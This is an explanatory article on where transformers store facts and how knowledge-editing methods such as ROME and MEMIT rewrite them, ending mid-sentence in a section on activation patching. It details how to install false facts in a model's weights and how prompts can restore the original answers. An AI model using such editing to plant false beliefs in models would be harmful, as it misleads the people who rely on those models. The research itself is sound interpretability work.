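# Where the original fact survives in a transformer after a knowledge edit

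## How a transformer recalls a fact and what an edit changes

Knowledge editing methods change a trained language model's answer to one factual question without retraining the model. They compute a small change to some of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and apply it. The edited model then gives the new answer to the question and to most rewordings of it, while its answers about other subjects stay largely the same. But the old answer can often still be recovered, in many cases just by putting suitable text before the question. Researchers disagree about which parts of the network restore it, and about whether those parts store the old fact or only pass it on from elsewhere.

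In this literature, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris", s is the Eiffel Tower, r is location in a city, and o is Paris. An edit keeps s and r but replaces o with a new object o*, such as Rome. Paris is then the original answer and Rome is the new answer. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) makes this Paris-to-Rome edit to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and the edited model's most probable continuation of the prompt is Rome.

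### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", two positions matter most. One is the last subject token, "Tower", which ends the subject's name. The other is the final position, "of", whose vector the model uses to compute its prediction.

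Each token begins as a long vector of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers: 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model in much of the early work, and 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Every layer contains an attention module and an MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron), and each module adds its output to the running vector. For a single token position,

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

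where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention module and m(l) the output of its MLP module. The running vector is the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes it as a workspace in which information accumulates from layer to layer. Since the modules only add, a later module can cancel an earlier contribution in just one way, by adding its opposite. An edit that makes one module add a vector favouring Rome does not by itself remove anything that other modules add in favour of Paris.

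An MLP module processes each token position separately. It multiplies the position's normalised vector by a first matrix and applies a nonlinear function to get a new vector k. It then multiplies k by a second matrix W to get its output m = Wk. Editing researchers treat W as a memory in which k is the lookup key and Wk is the value retrieved, so they call k the key vector. The two editing methods described below change W.

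Attention modules move information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. Each module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, write the contribution of one head to position t as

Δ(t) = W_O · Σⱼ A(t, j) V(j)

Here A(t, j) is the weight that the head places on source position j, V(j) is a linear function of the residual stream at j, and W_O is the head's output matrix. The sum has one term per source token, so a researcher can compute how much of a head's contribution at "of" comes from "Tower" and how much from any other word. The head's output depends on both the contents of the source vector and how the head's matrices transform them. A head could add "Paris" at the final position because the vector at some earlier token already contained Paris, or because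 the head's matrices map the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

The one-way flow also means that the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on the later words "is located in the city of". The vector is therefore the same whether the prompt turns out to be about the tower's city, height or builder.

### Four ways of measuring what a component does

Ablation means setting a component's output to zero and observing what goes wrong. If the model stops answering "Paris" when a certain head is ablated, the answer depended on that head. But other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused.

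In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal vector from one run of the model into the same place in another run and lets the computation continue. Suppose the second prompt concerns the Brandenburg Gate. If copying in the first run's vector at "Tower" changes the output from Berlin to Paris, that vector carries enough information to determine the answer, at least with everything else in the second run left as it was. The choice of runs determines what a patch can reveal. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to edited models by copying vectors from a run in which extra text precedes the question into a run with the question alone.

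The logit lens converts a vector from the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every word in the vocabulary by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as though no layers remained. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes this as pausing the model early. Applying the same operation to the output of a single head or MLP is called direct logit attribution, and it measures how much that component alone raises or lowers the score for "Paris". Both methods work because the residual stream is a sum and the step from it to the scores is close to linear. Both are approximations, and they are less accurate in early layers, where a vector may carry information in a form that only later layers convert into words.

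Causal tracing is a form of patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed to find where a fact enters the computation. They ran each prompt three times. The clean run is the ordinary one. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general, so that the model lost most of the information about which subject the prompt named. The last run kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean value. If P(o) is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P_c(o) in the corrupted run and P_r(o) in the run with restoration, then

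total effect = P(o) − P_c(o)

indirect effect = P_r(o) − P_c(o)

A large indirect effect means that the restored vector alone, in the midst of noise, brings back a good part of the answer.

Averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, the probability of the right token was 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points at the best layer, the fifteenth. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored each kind of output across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position, where restoring clean attention outputs in a window around layer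 32 raised the answer's probability to 16.5%.

A further test froze the MLP modules at "Tower" in their corrupted state. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring it in higher layers still did. The lower-layer vectors therefore depended on the MLPs above them to produce the answer, while the higher-layer vectors already included the MLPs' contribution. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. From these results the paper inferred that MLP modules in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

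The averages support that inference for regions of GPT-2 XL, but not for individual layers, because the module results come from ten-layer windows. The averages also don't hold for every fact. With "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for the manufacturer was "Windows", and with "Madame de Montesson", the place of death seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame". Tracing is also a poor guide to where an edit will work, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported.

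### The account of recall from 2023

Causal tracing located two regions but did not show how the answer gets from one to the other. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed that recall happens in three steps, based on about 1,200 correctly answered questions each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. First, early MLP modules add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Second, information about the relation reaches the final position. Third, attention in later layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject vector.

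To study the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the subject vector and took the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of these tokens that matched words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they called the attributes rate. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Removing the updates of ten consecutive early MLP modules at that token cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates instead cut it by less than 30%. For the Eiffel Tower, the vector at "Tower" would therefore come to hold Paris among many other things, which is consistent with the model not yet having processed any question.

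To trace how information moves, Geva and colleagues set chosen attention weights to zero so that the final position could not draw on certain tokens within a window of layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the subject's attributes do. One weakness of the method is that information may already have passed between two positions in layers below the blocked window.

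The evidence on extraction comes from the updates that each module adds at the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 questions, at least one attention update had the eventual answer as its top word under the logit lens, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. When the researchers blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure dropped to 30.2%.

When attention did extract the answer in this experiment, the answer's average rank in the subject vector was about 1,000. A fact can therefore be present at the subject token, in a form that a later head converts into the right word, even when the logit lens ranks hundreds of other words above it. A poor rank for "Paris" at the token "Tower" is thus weak evidence that the token's vector contains nothing about Paris.

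Geva and colleagues also examined the heads' own weights. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose matrices placed the answer among the ten strongest associations for a token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The method is rough because it uses plain word embeddings as input to the heads, whereas a running model would supply enriched vectors. If the links are real, though, part of the association between the tower and Paris is stored in the weights of late attention heads, which an edit to an MLP matrix doesn't change.

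### What later work has amended

In their 2026 review of the field, Popovič and Färber still treat this outline as the standard account, but they note that retrieval involves several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the last token, whose contributions add up.

Chughtai and colleagues, who worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, argue that the model recalls a fact by adding up several contributions. They used direct logit attribution, split by source token, to sort the attention heads that contribute at the final position. Subject heads draw mostly on the subject's tokens and raise the logits of words connected with the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads draw mostly on the relation's tokens and promote many possible objects. When the prompt asks for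 a capital, they promote many cities, in nearly the same proportions for every subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP modules at the final position also promote the relation's possible objects. No single contribution has to be sufficient alone, because the right answer wins by being promoted by all of them.

On this account, the question about the Eiffel Tower produces some contributions that boost Paris because of the tower, and others that boost cities in general, including both Paris and Rome. An edit at "Tower" can change the first group through the vector that the subject heads read, but it cannot directly change the second.

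The same division of labour appears when models recall facts that change over time. For questions whose answer depends on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) reports one route through heads that draw on the subject vector and another through upper-layer MLP modules, which turn the date into a preference for the object that fits the year. At every layer in all four models, the set of heads that drew on the subject changed more when the relation changed than when the date did. Late MLPs thus play a larger part in choosing the answer than the 2023 outline described.

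The 2022 result also depends on the type of model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. The GPT models and most of the LLaMA models matched the 2022 result: early MLP modules had the strongest effect at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token also had a strong effect.

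Choe and colleagues' tests did not all agree. Corrupting the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, while corrupting the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. But when they set attention outputs to zero across five layers at a time, the Qwen models lost many of the subject's attributes. They attribute the difference to attention having other paths for the same information when one layer fails. Early attention in Qwen evidently contributes something, but these tests do not show that it stores the facts. This matters for edited models because Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on a LLaMA model and two Qwen models.

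Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, copied the subject's vectors after a given layer into all higher layers, so that the subject was not processed further. With 2,000 prompts per model, the model could still recall the answer when the vectors were copied from as early as layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. Enrichment ends early, as the 2023 account holds, but it takes several layers, some of them not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, the model has another set of layers that can do the same job.

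The finished vector is not always enough, either. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it only to the layers above and gave all the lower layers data about a different subject, LLaMA missed the answer in 44.5% of cases. Later tokens must therefore sometimes take information from the subject before enrichment is complete. Together, these results weaken the idea that the model keeps "Eiffel Tower, Paris" in a single place, which is close to the starting assumption of a method that rewrites one matrix.

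### How ROME computes an edit

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their reading of the causal traces. If a middle MLP module recalls the tower's properties at "Tower", then changing that module's output there should change the answer. ROME changes only the second matrix W of one MLP module.

The procedure first computes a key for the subject, called k*. It runs the model on short texts that have different random openings and end in the subject's name, then averages the key vectors at the last subject token. Averaging is necessary because the key depends on the text before the subject, which also means that the key in any actual prompt will differ somewhat from k*.

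The next step is to find the value v*, the output that the module should produce. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the module's normal output at "Tower". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. All other weights stay unchanged during this search, including any that favour Paris, so v* has to produce the answer "Rome" despite whatever the rest of the network still contributes.

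What remains is to find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* and disturbs other outputs as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys for which W already returns suitable values, and let V hold those values. ROME assumes that W is the best least-squares fit to them, in other words that W minimises ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The matrix C = KKᵀ records how large the stored keys are in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The original training keys are not available, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text.

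The new matrix should minimise ‖W'K − V‖² under the condition W'k* = v*. Introducing a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

W'C = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W leaves (W' − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, and on the assumption that it has an inverse, this becomes

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition W'k* = v* now fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by k* yields v* = Wk* + Λ (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k*, so Λ is v* − Wk* divided by the number (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k*. The complete update is

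W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((k*)ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Let ΔW stand for W' − W. For any key k, the edit adds to the module's output the vector

ΔWk = α(k) · (v* − Wk*), where α(k) = (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k / ((k*)ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This added vector is the edit write. It is always a multiple of v* − Wk*, the new value minus the old value at k*, and only the multiplier α(k) depends on the key. At k*, α is 1, so the old output Wk* cancels and the module outputs v*. At every other key, the module still produces its old output Wk, plus α(k) times the same fixed vector.

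### A worked example

For example, suppose the keys are two-dimensional, with C = diag(4, 1) and k* = (1, 1). This C means that stored keys are typically twice as large along the first coordinate as along the second, so a change to W in the first direction would disturb more of what the matrix already does. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

Now take the key k = (1, 0). Its cosine with k* is 1/√2, about 0.71, which looks like a fair degree of similarity. Yet (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k is 0.25, and α(k) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The key receives a fifth of the full write. Let w1 and w2 be the columns of W. Before the edit the output at k was w1, and the output at k* was w1 + w2. After the edit the output at k is

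w1 + 0.2(v* − w1 − w2) = 0.8w1 − 0.2w2 + 0.2v*

Four fifths of the old output is still there. Other keys fare differently:

| Key | Cosine with k* | Share of the write, α | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), equal to k* | 1 | 1 | v* |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.2w2 − 0.8w1 + 0.8v* |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.8w1 − 0.2w2 + 0.2v* |
| (4, −1) | 0.51 | 0 | 4w1 − w2, as before |

Two keys with the same cosine receive very different shares of the write, and a key with a cosine of 0.51 receives nothing. Cosine similarity therefore does not reliably predict how far an edit reaches. The shares depend on the weighting by C⁻¹, which favours directions in which stored keys are small. If C were the identity matrix, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half of the write.

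The edit replaces the output at one key and leaves much of the matrix's response to other keys unchanged. In a real model with D-dimensional keys, the keys that receive no write form a subspace of D − 1 dimensions. This is mostly intentional, because the edit should not change the stored locations of the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate. But the formula does not account for what a key means, so whether a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gets the full write depends only on how close its key is to k*, as measured by C⁻¹. Experiments are needed to determine how far real keys stray from k* and how the remaining old output affects the answer.

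ROME edits are also directional. Meng and colleagues point out that linking the Space Needle to Seattle and linking Seattle to the Space Needle require separate edits. Asking for the famous tower of Paris without naming it also produces a different key at a different token, so the edit at "Eiffel Tower" may have little or no effect.

### How MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change across several MLP modules. In GPT-J, these are the modules in layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown that MLPs matter.

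MEMIT begins at the top of the range. Let L be the last layer to edit, and h the residual stream at the last subject token after that layer. Gradient descent finds a vector z that would make the model answer "Rome" if it stood in the place of h. The difference z − h is what the edited layers have to supply between them. Starting from the lowest, each layer l takes on the portion

r(l) = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

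In GPT-J, the program assigns layer 3 a sixth of the difference. It then runs the model again to obtain the new h, assigns layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until it assigns layer 8 all that remains. If every layer contributed exactly its assigned portion, each would contribute a sixth of the original difference.

Within a layer, MEMIT collects the keys of all the new facts as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the corresponding portions as the columns of R. The weight change is

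ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

with C₀ in the role that C has in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly old associations count against new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods pursue the same goal, to preserve old outputs while memorising new ones. ROME treats the new association as a strict condition, whereas MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise.

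In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and a single new fact at key k* = (1, 1), this compromise means that the formula delivers 56% (1.25/2.25) of the intended change at k* and 11% (0.25/2.25) at (1, 0). The change at (1, 0) is one fifth of the change at k*, just as in ROME. Later layers can make up part of the shortfall because MEMIT recalculates the remaining change after each step.

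A MEMIT edit therefore changes more matrices than a ROME edit, each by a smaller amount. Neither method changes the embeddings, the attention heads, the first matrix of any MLP module, or any MLP module outside the chosen layers.

### CounterFact and what counts as a successful edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that most later studies of editing use. Each record contains a true fact, a false object to replace the true one, two paraphrase prompts that put the same fact in other words, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects with the same original object. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, a neighbourhood prompt would be about another landmark in Paris, which the edited model should still place there.

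The efficacy score is the share of edits after which o* is more probable than o on the original prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to the rewordings. The neighbourhood score is how often the true object is more probable than the false one for the other subjects. In GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records, ROME scored 100.0% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects. The unedited model scored 78.1% on neighbouring subjects.

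All three scores compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. A ROME edit passes if Rome is more probable than Paris on the prompts in the record, even if something elsewhere in the network could still favour Paris. Rewording the prompts reduced the new answer's average lead from 97.9 percentage points to 62.7.

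## When edited models return to the old answer

An edited model can pass all of CounterFact's tests and still return to the old answer when that answer appears earlier in the prompt. Xie and colleagues call such an edit superficial. In their example, ROME changes LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's completion of "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the edited model completes the same words with Joe Biden.

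### Definition and measures

Let f' be the edited model and I the set of all prompts that ask for relation r of subject s. Let a be a text placed before such a prompt x, and a ⊕ x the two joined together. The edit from o to o* is superficial if

f'(x) = o* and f'(a ⊕ x) = o

where x belongs to I and a belongs to a set A of preceding texts. The set contains three kinds of text, all made from the original answer. Xie and colleagues give an example of each:

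- Encyclopedia text is a summary of up to three sentences from the old answer's Wikipedia article. After an edit that moves the headquarters of the CTV Television Network from Toronto to London, a passage about Toronto's population and region precedes the prompt about CTV.
- Repetition is the old answer written several times. After an edit that makes the BBC Tim Cook's employer, the word "Apple" appears ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
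- A question names the subject, the relation and the old answer together. After an edit that credits Internet Explorer 10 to IBM, "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" precedes "Internet Explorer 10 was created by". A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote these questions.

All of these examples put the old answer into the prompt, where the model could copy it, but none includes the original fact. The Toronto passage does not mention CTV, and the question about Microsoft is left unanswered.

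A preceding text and a prompt together make up a probe. Two measures count how often probes bring the old answer back:

OM = share of probes for which f'(a ⊕ x) = o

OP = share of probes for which P(o | a ⊕ x) > P(o* | a ⊕ x)

OM requires the model to produce the old answer, whereas OP only requires the old answer to be more probable than the new one, so OP is never lower than OM. The gap between them is the share of probes where the old answer is more probable than the new one but a third answer is more probable than both. It is usually a few percentage points but can be much larger. For MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with encyclopedia text before prompts from the ZsRE dataset, OM was 31.82% and OP was 95.45%. On most of these probes, the edited model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one but produced neither.

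Neither measure tests whether the model gives the new answer when nothing precedes the prompt, which is the first half of the definition. OM is thus the share of probes that produce the old answer, so it can include a few edits that never worked.

### How often the old answer returned

Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Five were ROME, MEMIT and three later methods that build on them (PMET, r-ROME and AlphaEdit). AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that should not affect other stored facts. The other two were ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact (FT) and MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the weight changes.

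The probes came from two datasets, with 1,011 from CounterFact and 469 from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions and answers. Of the CounterFact probes, 323 used encyclopedia text, 484 used repetition and 204 used a question. The table shows the results, in per cent, for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on the CounterFact probes with encyclopedia text. Efficacy and the paraphrase score are the usual measures, taken without the preceding text.

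| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | OM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 100 | 80.51 | 49.45 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 65.25 | 35.16 |
| ROME | 100 | 94.92 | 54.95 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 94.07 | 52.75 |
| PMET | 94.92 | 85.59 | 70.33 |
| r-ROME | 96.61 | 92.37 | 54.95 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 83.90 | 72.53 |

Efficacy barely predicts how often the old answer returns (OM) here. ROME and AlphaEdit both have perfect efficacy, yet the old answer returned for 55% of the probes with ROME and 73% with AlphaEdit. MEND has the lowest OM but also the worst paraphrase score, perhaps because a method can damage the old answer without establishing the new one well.

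Small differences in the table mean little. All seven OM values are multiples of 1/91, so they probably come from 91 probes, which would put PMET and AlphaEdit two probes apart. The ranking of the methods also changes from model to model. With the same kind of text, MEMIT's OM was 34.52% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.21% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, while ROME's stayed between 55% and 60% in all three models.

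The kind of text also mattered, but not consistently. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, questions gave an OM between 29% and 40% and were less effective than encyclopedia text at bringing back the old answer for all seven methods, though only slightly for MEND. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, questions brought back the old answer for 55% to 68% of the probes.

### Why these rates do not apply to all edits

The percentages cover only probes that had already made at least one edited model return the old answer. Xie and colleagues began with facts that the unedited model answered correctly and wrote probes for each. They then edited the model with ROME, ran the probes, and kept only those that produced the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and merged the three sets.

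OM on selected probes does not show whether a failure is rare or common. Suppose ROME, MEMIT and MEND each edit the same 1,000 facts, and each fails on 50 of them, with 90 different facts among the failures. The final dataset contains those 90 facts, so each method has an OM of 50/90, or 56%, although it fails on only 5% of edits. If each method instead failed on 500 facts, with 900 different facts among the failures, its OM would still be 56%, although it would fail on half of the edits.

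The selection also sets a minimum for the OM values. If the final evaluation repeats the same edits on the same model, each probe must count toward the OM value of at least one of the three methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The three values must then add up to at least 100%, an average of 33%, however rare reversion is among edits in general. In the table they add up to 143%. The paper gives the number of probes that passed the selection but not the number tried, so readers can't calculate the overall rate of reversion.

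The results for the other four methods are more informative because those methods were not used to select the probes. PMET and AlphaEdit reverted on more than 70% of probes that the researchers had chosen for defeating other methods, so the weakness is evidently not limited to one algorithm. Selection also cannot explain why AlphaEdit did worse than ROME in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, since choosing probes that defeat ROME raises ROME's OM.

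The study establishes that reversion happens with every method tested and in models from two families, and that the standard scores don't detect it. It doesn't establish how often it happens. The rates also don't locate the old fact, because they fit several explanations equally well: the preceding text might weaken the edit at the subject, retrieve the old fact from weights that the edit never changed, or only provide a word to copy.

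### Choosing between the two answers

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested edited models by asking them to choose between the old and the new answer. The tests used 1,000 facts from ZsRE, mostly with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Unlike CounterFact's edits, which install false answers, these edits replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one. For example, the unedited model named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind.

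In the basic test, the prompt listed the old and new answers as options, and the model replied with a letter. Another version added a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure". The researchers call it surface compliance when a model gives the new answer when answering in its own words but does not select it from the options.

The study compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to compute its weight changes, and UltraEdit, which needs no training. It also placed short passages before the question. Some, written by the unedited model, supported the old answer. Others supported the new answer or a third answer, or were irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model wrote or chose the new answer.

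| Model | Wrote it freely | Chose it, no passage | Chose it after a passage for the old answer | Chose it after an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 69.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 |

With RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 72.5% of the facts but chose it for only 41.9%, not far above the unedited model. This gap was not visible in the probabilities, since the log-probability of the new answer exceeded that of the old one by 8.17 on average, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1 if the logarithms are natural. AlphaEdit showed no such gap, at least in the totals. Surface compliance is thus a serious problem for two of the three methods, but less widespread than Gu and colleagues suggest when they call it pervasive.

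When a passage in the prompt supported the old answer, AlphaEdit's share of new answers fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than in the unedited model. An irrelevant passage reduced it only to 69.4%, so the passage's content caused most of the drop. Xie and colleagues' probes had a similar effect, and both results are ambiguous for the same reason: models follow text in the prompt whether or not their weights contain the fact. When a passage supported the new answer, even the unedited model gave that answer in 88.5% of cases. The old answer's return after a supporting passage is therefore poor evidence that the old fact survived the edit.

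The result without any passage is better evidence, because the prompt then offers both answers on equal terms. When a model edited with RLEdit picks the old answer, something other than the prompt must favour it. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because the unedited model's choices shifted by a few points with the wording and order of the options, and UltraEdit's advantage over it is only 3.6 points. The paper also reports RLEdit and UltraEdit as below the unedited model in its text but slightly above it in its table.

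A second experiment edited the same facts three times, first to the correct answer, then to a false one that differed from the model's original answer, and then back to the correct answer. With AlphaEdit, the model chose that round's target answer for 79.4% of the facts after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the figures were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. In the second round, the model also returned to its original answer for many facts. Gu and colleagues conclude that successive edits leave residues that later edits do not remove. General damage to the model could explain part of the decline, since AlphaEdit also lowered its scores on standard benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

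The study describes surface compliance as a failure to overwrite the model's internal memory, but it examined only outputs and probabilities. AlphaEdit changed the second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed matrices on the input side of the MLP modules in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. The methods also compute their changes in quite different ways. No experiment separated these two differences, so it is unclear whether editing later layers caused the weaker results.

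### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

If an edit taught the model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) with nine methods that edit at the subject, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and counted how often the output matched the new answer exactly.

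They also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. The score for this test is the share of "true" replies. It leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, as well as those for which it gave no clear verdict beforehand. These are the results for MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Judged the new fact true |
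|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |

On three of the four datasets, the new answer appeared after "is not" in more than half of the cases with every method. On the fourth, Wiki-Counterfact, the rates for the nine methods in this model were between 4.2% and 8.2%, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that all the methods collapse under negation on all four datasets. Editing with a negated sentence made little difference. When MEMIT used "is not English" as its training text on Multi-CounterFact, the model still answered "English" to the ordinary prompt in 81.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues infer that the edit creates a shortcut from the subject's name to the new word, largely regardless of the words between them.

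Two things limit this inference. The study has no results for unedited models on negated prompts, so some of the insensitivity to "not" may predate the edit. The scores also count only the new answer, so they don't show how often "French" came back, and a model that still treated Darrieux as a native French speaker could correctly output "English" after "is not". The negation test therefore measures how indiscriminately the new answer appears and gives almost no information about the old one.

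The true-or-false test comes closer to detecting the old fact. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer in 93.4% of cases but accepted the corresponding statement as true in only 37.3%. Presumably, it had also rejected most of the remaining statements before the edit. The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates the failure because it excludes statements the model accepted both before and after the edit but includes those it accepted only before. The researchers also did not test whether the model would affirm "French", and its rejection of "English" does not establish that it would.

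Negation gives a clue about location that the other tests don't, because the words "is not" come after the subject. The vector at "Darrieux" and the edit write are therefore the same in the "is" and "is not" prompts. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model gave the new answer in 77.5% of cases after "is" and 6.2% after "is not", so later tokens can determine whether the edit takes effect. In the true-or-false test and in Xie and colleagues' probes, the added text comes before the subject and can change the key vector. The multiple-choice test puts the instruction and any passage before the subject and the answer options after it. In these other tests, a failure could begin at the subject token or anywhere after it.

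## Early layers at the last subject token

The edit acts at the last subject token. If text before the prompt weakens the new answer there, later layers have less of it to pass on. Xie and colleagues tested this position with activation patching.

### Patching the subject vector

The experiment used two runs of the same edited model. In the first, the model read only the plain question, such as "The President of the United States is". In the second, a text such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" preceded the same words. Xie and colleagues recorded the residual stream in both runs. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the vector at the last subject token, "States", with the vector at "States" from the second run. They let the remaining layers run as usual and recorded the final probabilities of the old and new answers. They did this for each layer in turn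 and compared the results with the average probabilities in the unpatched first run.

The patched run contains only the plain question, so the final position cannot copy "Joe Biden" directly from the preceding text. Any effect has to come through the vector at "States".

In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with both ROME and MEMIT edits, the replacement had an effect mainly in the early layers, where it mostly lowered the probability of the new answer. Patching the final position in later layers had a stronger effect, making the old answer more probable than the new one.

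Late patches at "States" have a weak effect because attention has already carried information from the unpatched vector to later tokens, so the weak effect does not show that the two vectors become alike again. The patch also copies every change the preceding text made to the vector, including any trace of "Joe Biden" that attention has brought to "States". Because it copies these changes all at once, the experiment does not show how the preceding text changed the vector.

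### A weaker new answer or a stronger old one

The preceding text could help the old answer build up at the subject token, or it could keep the new answer from building up. Xie and colleagues thought the second more plausible because the new answer's probability fell so much, and they used the logit lens to check. For the new answer they defined an inhibition score at each layer l:

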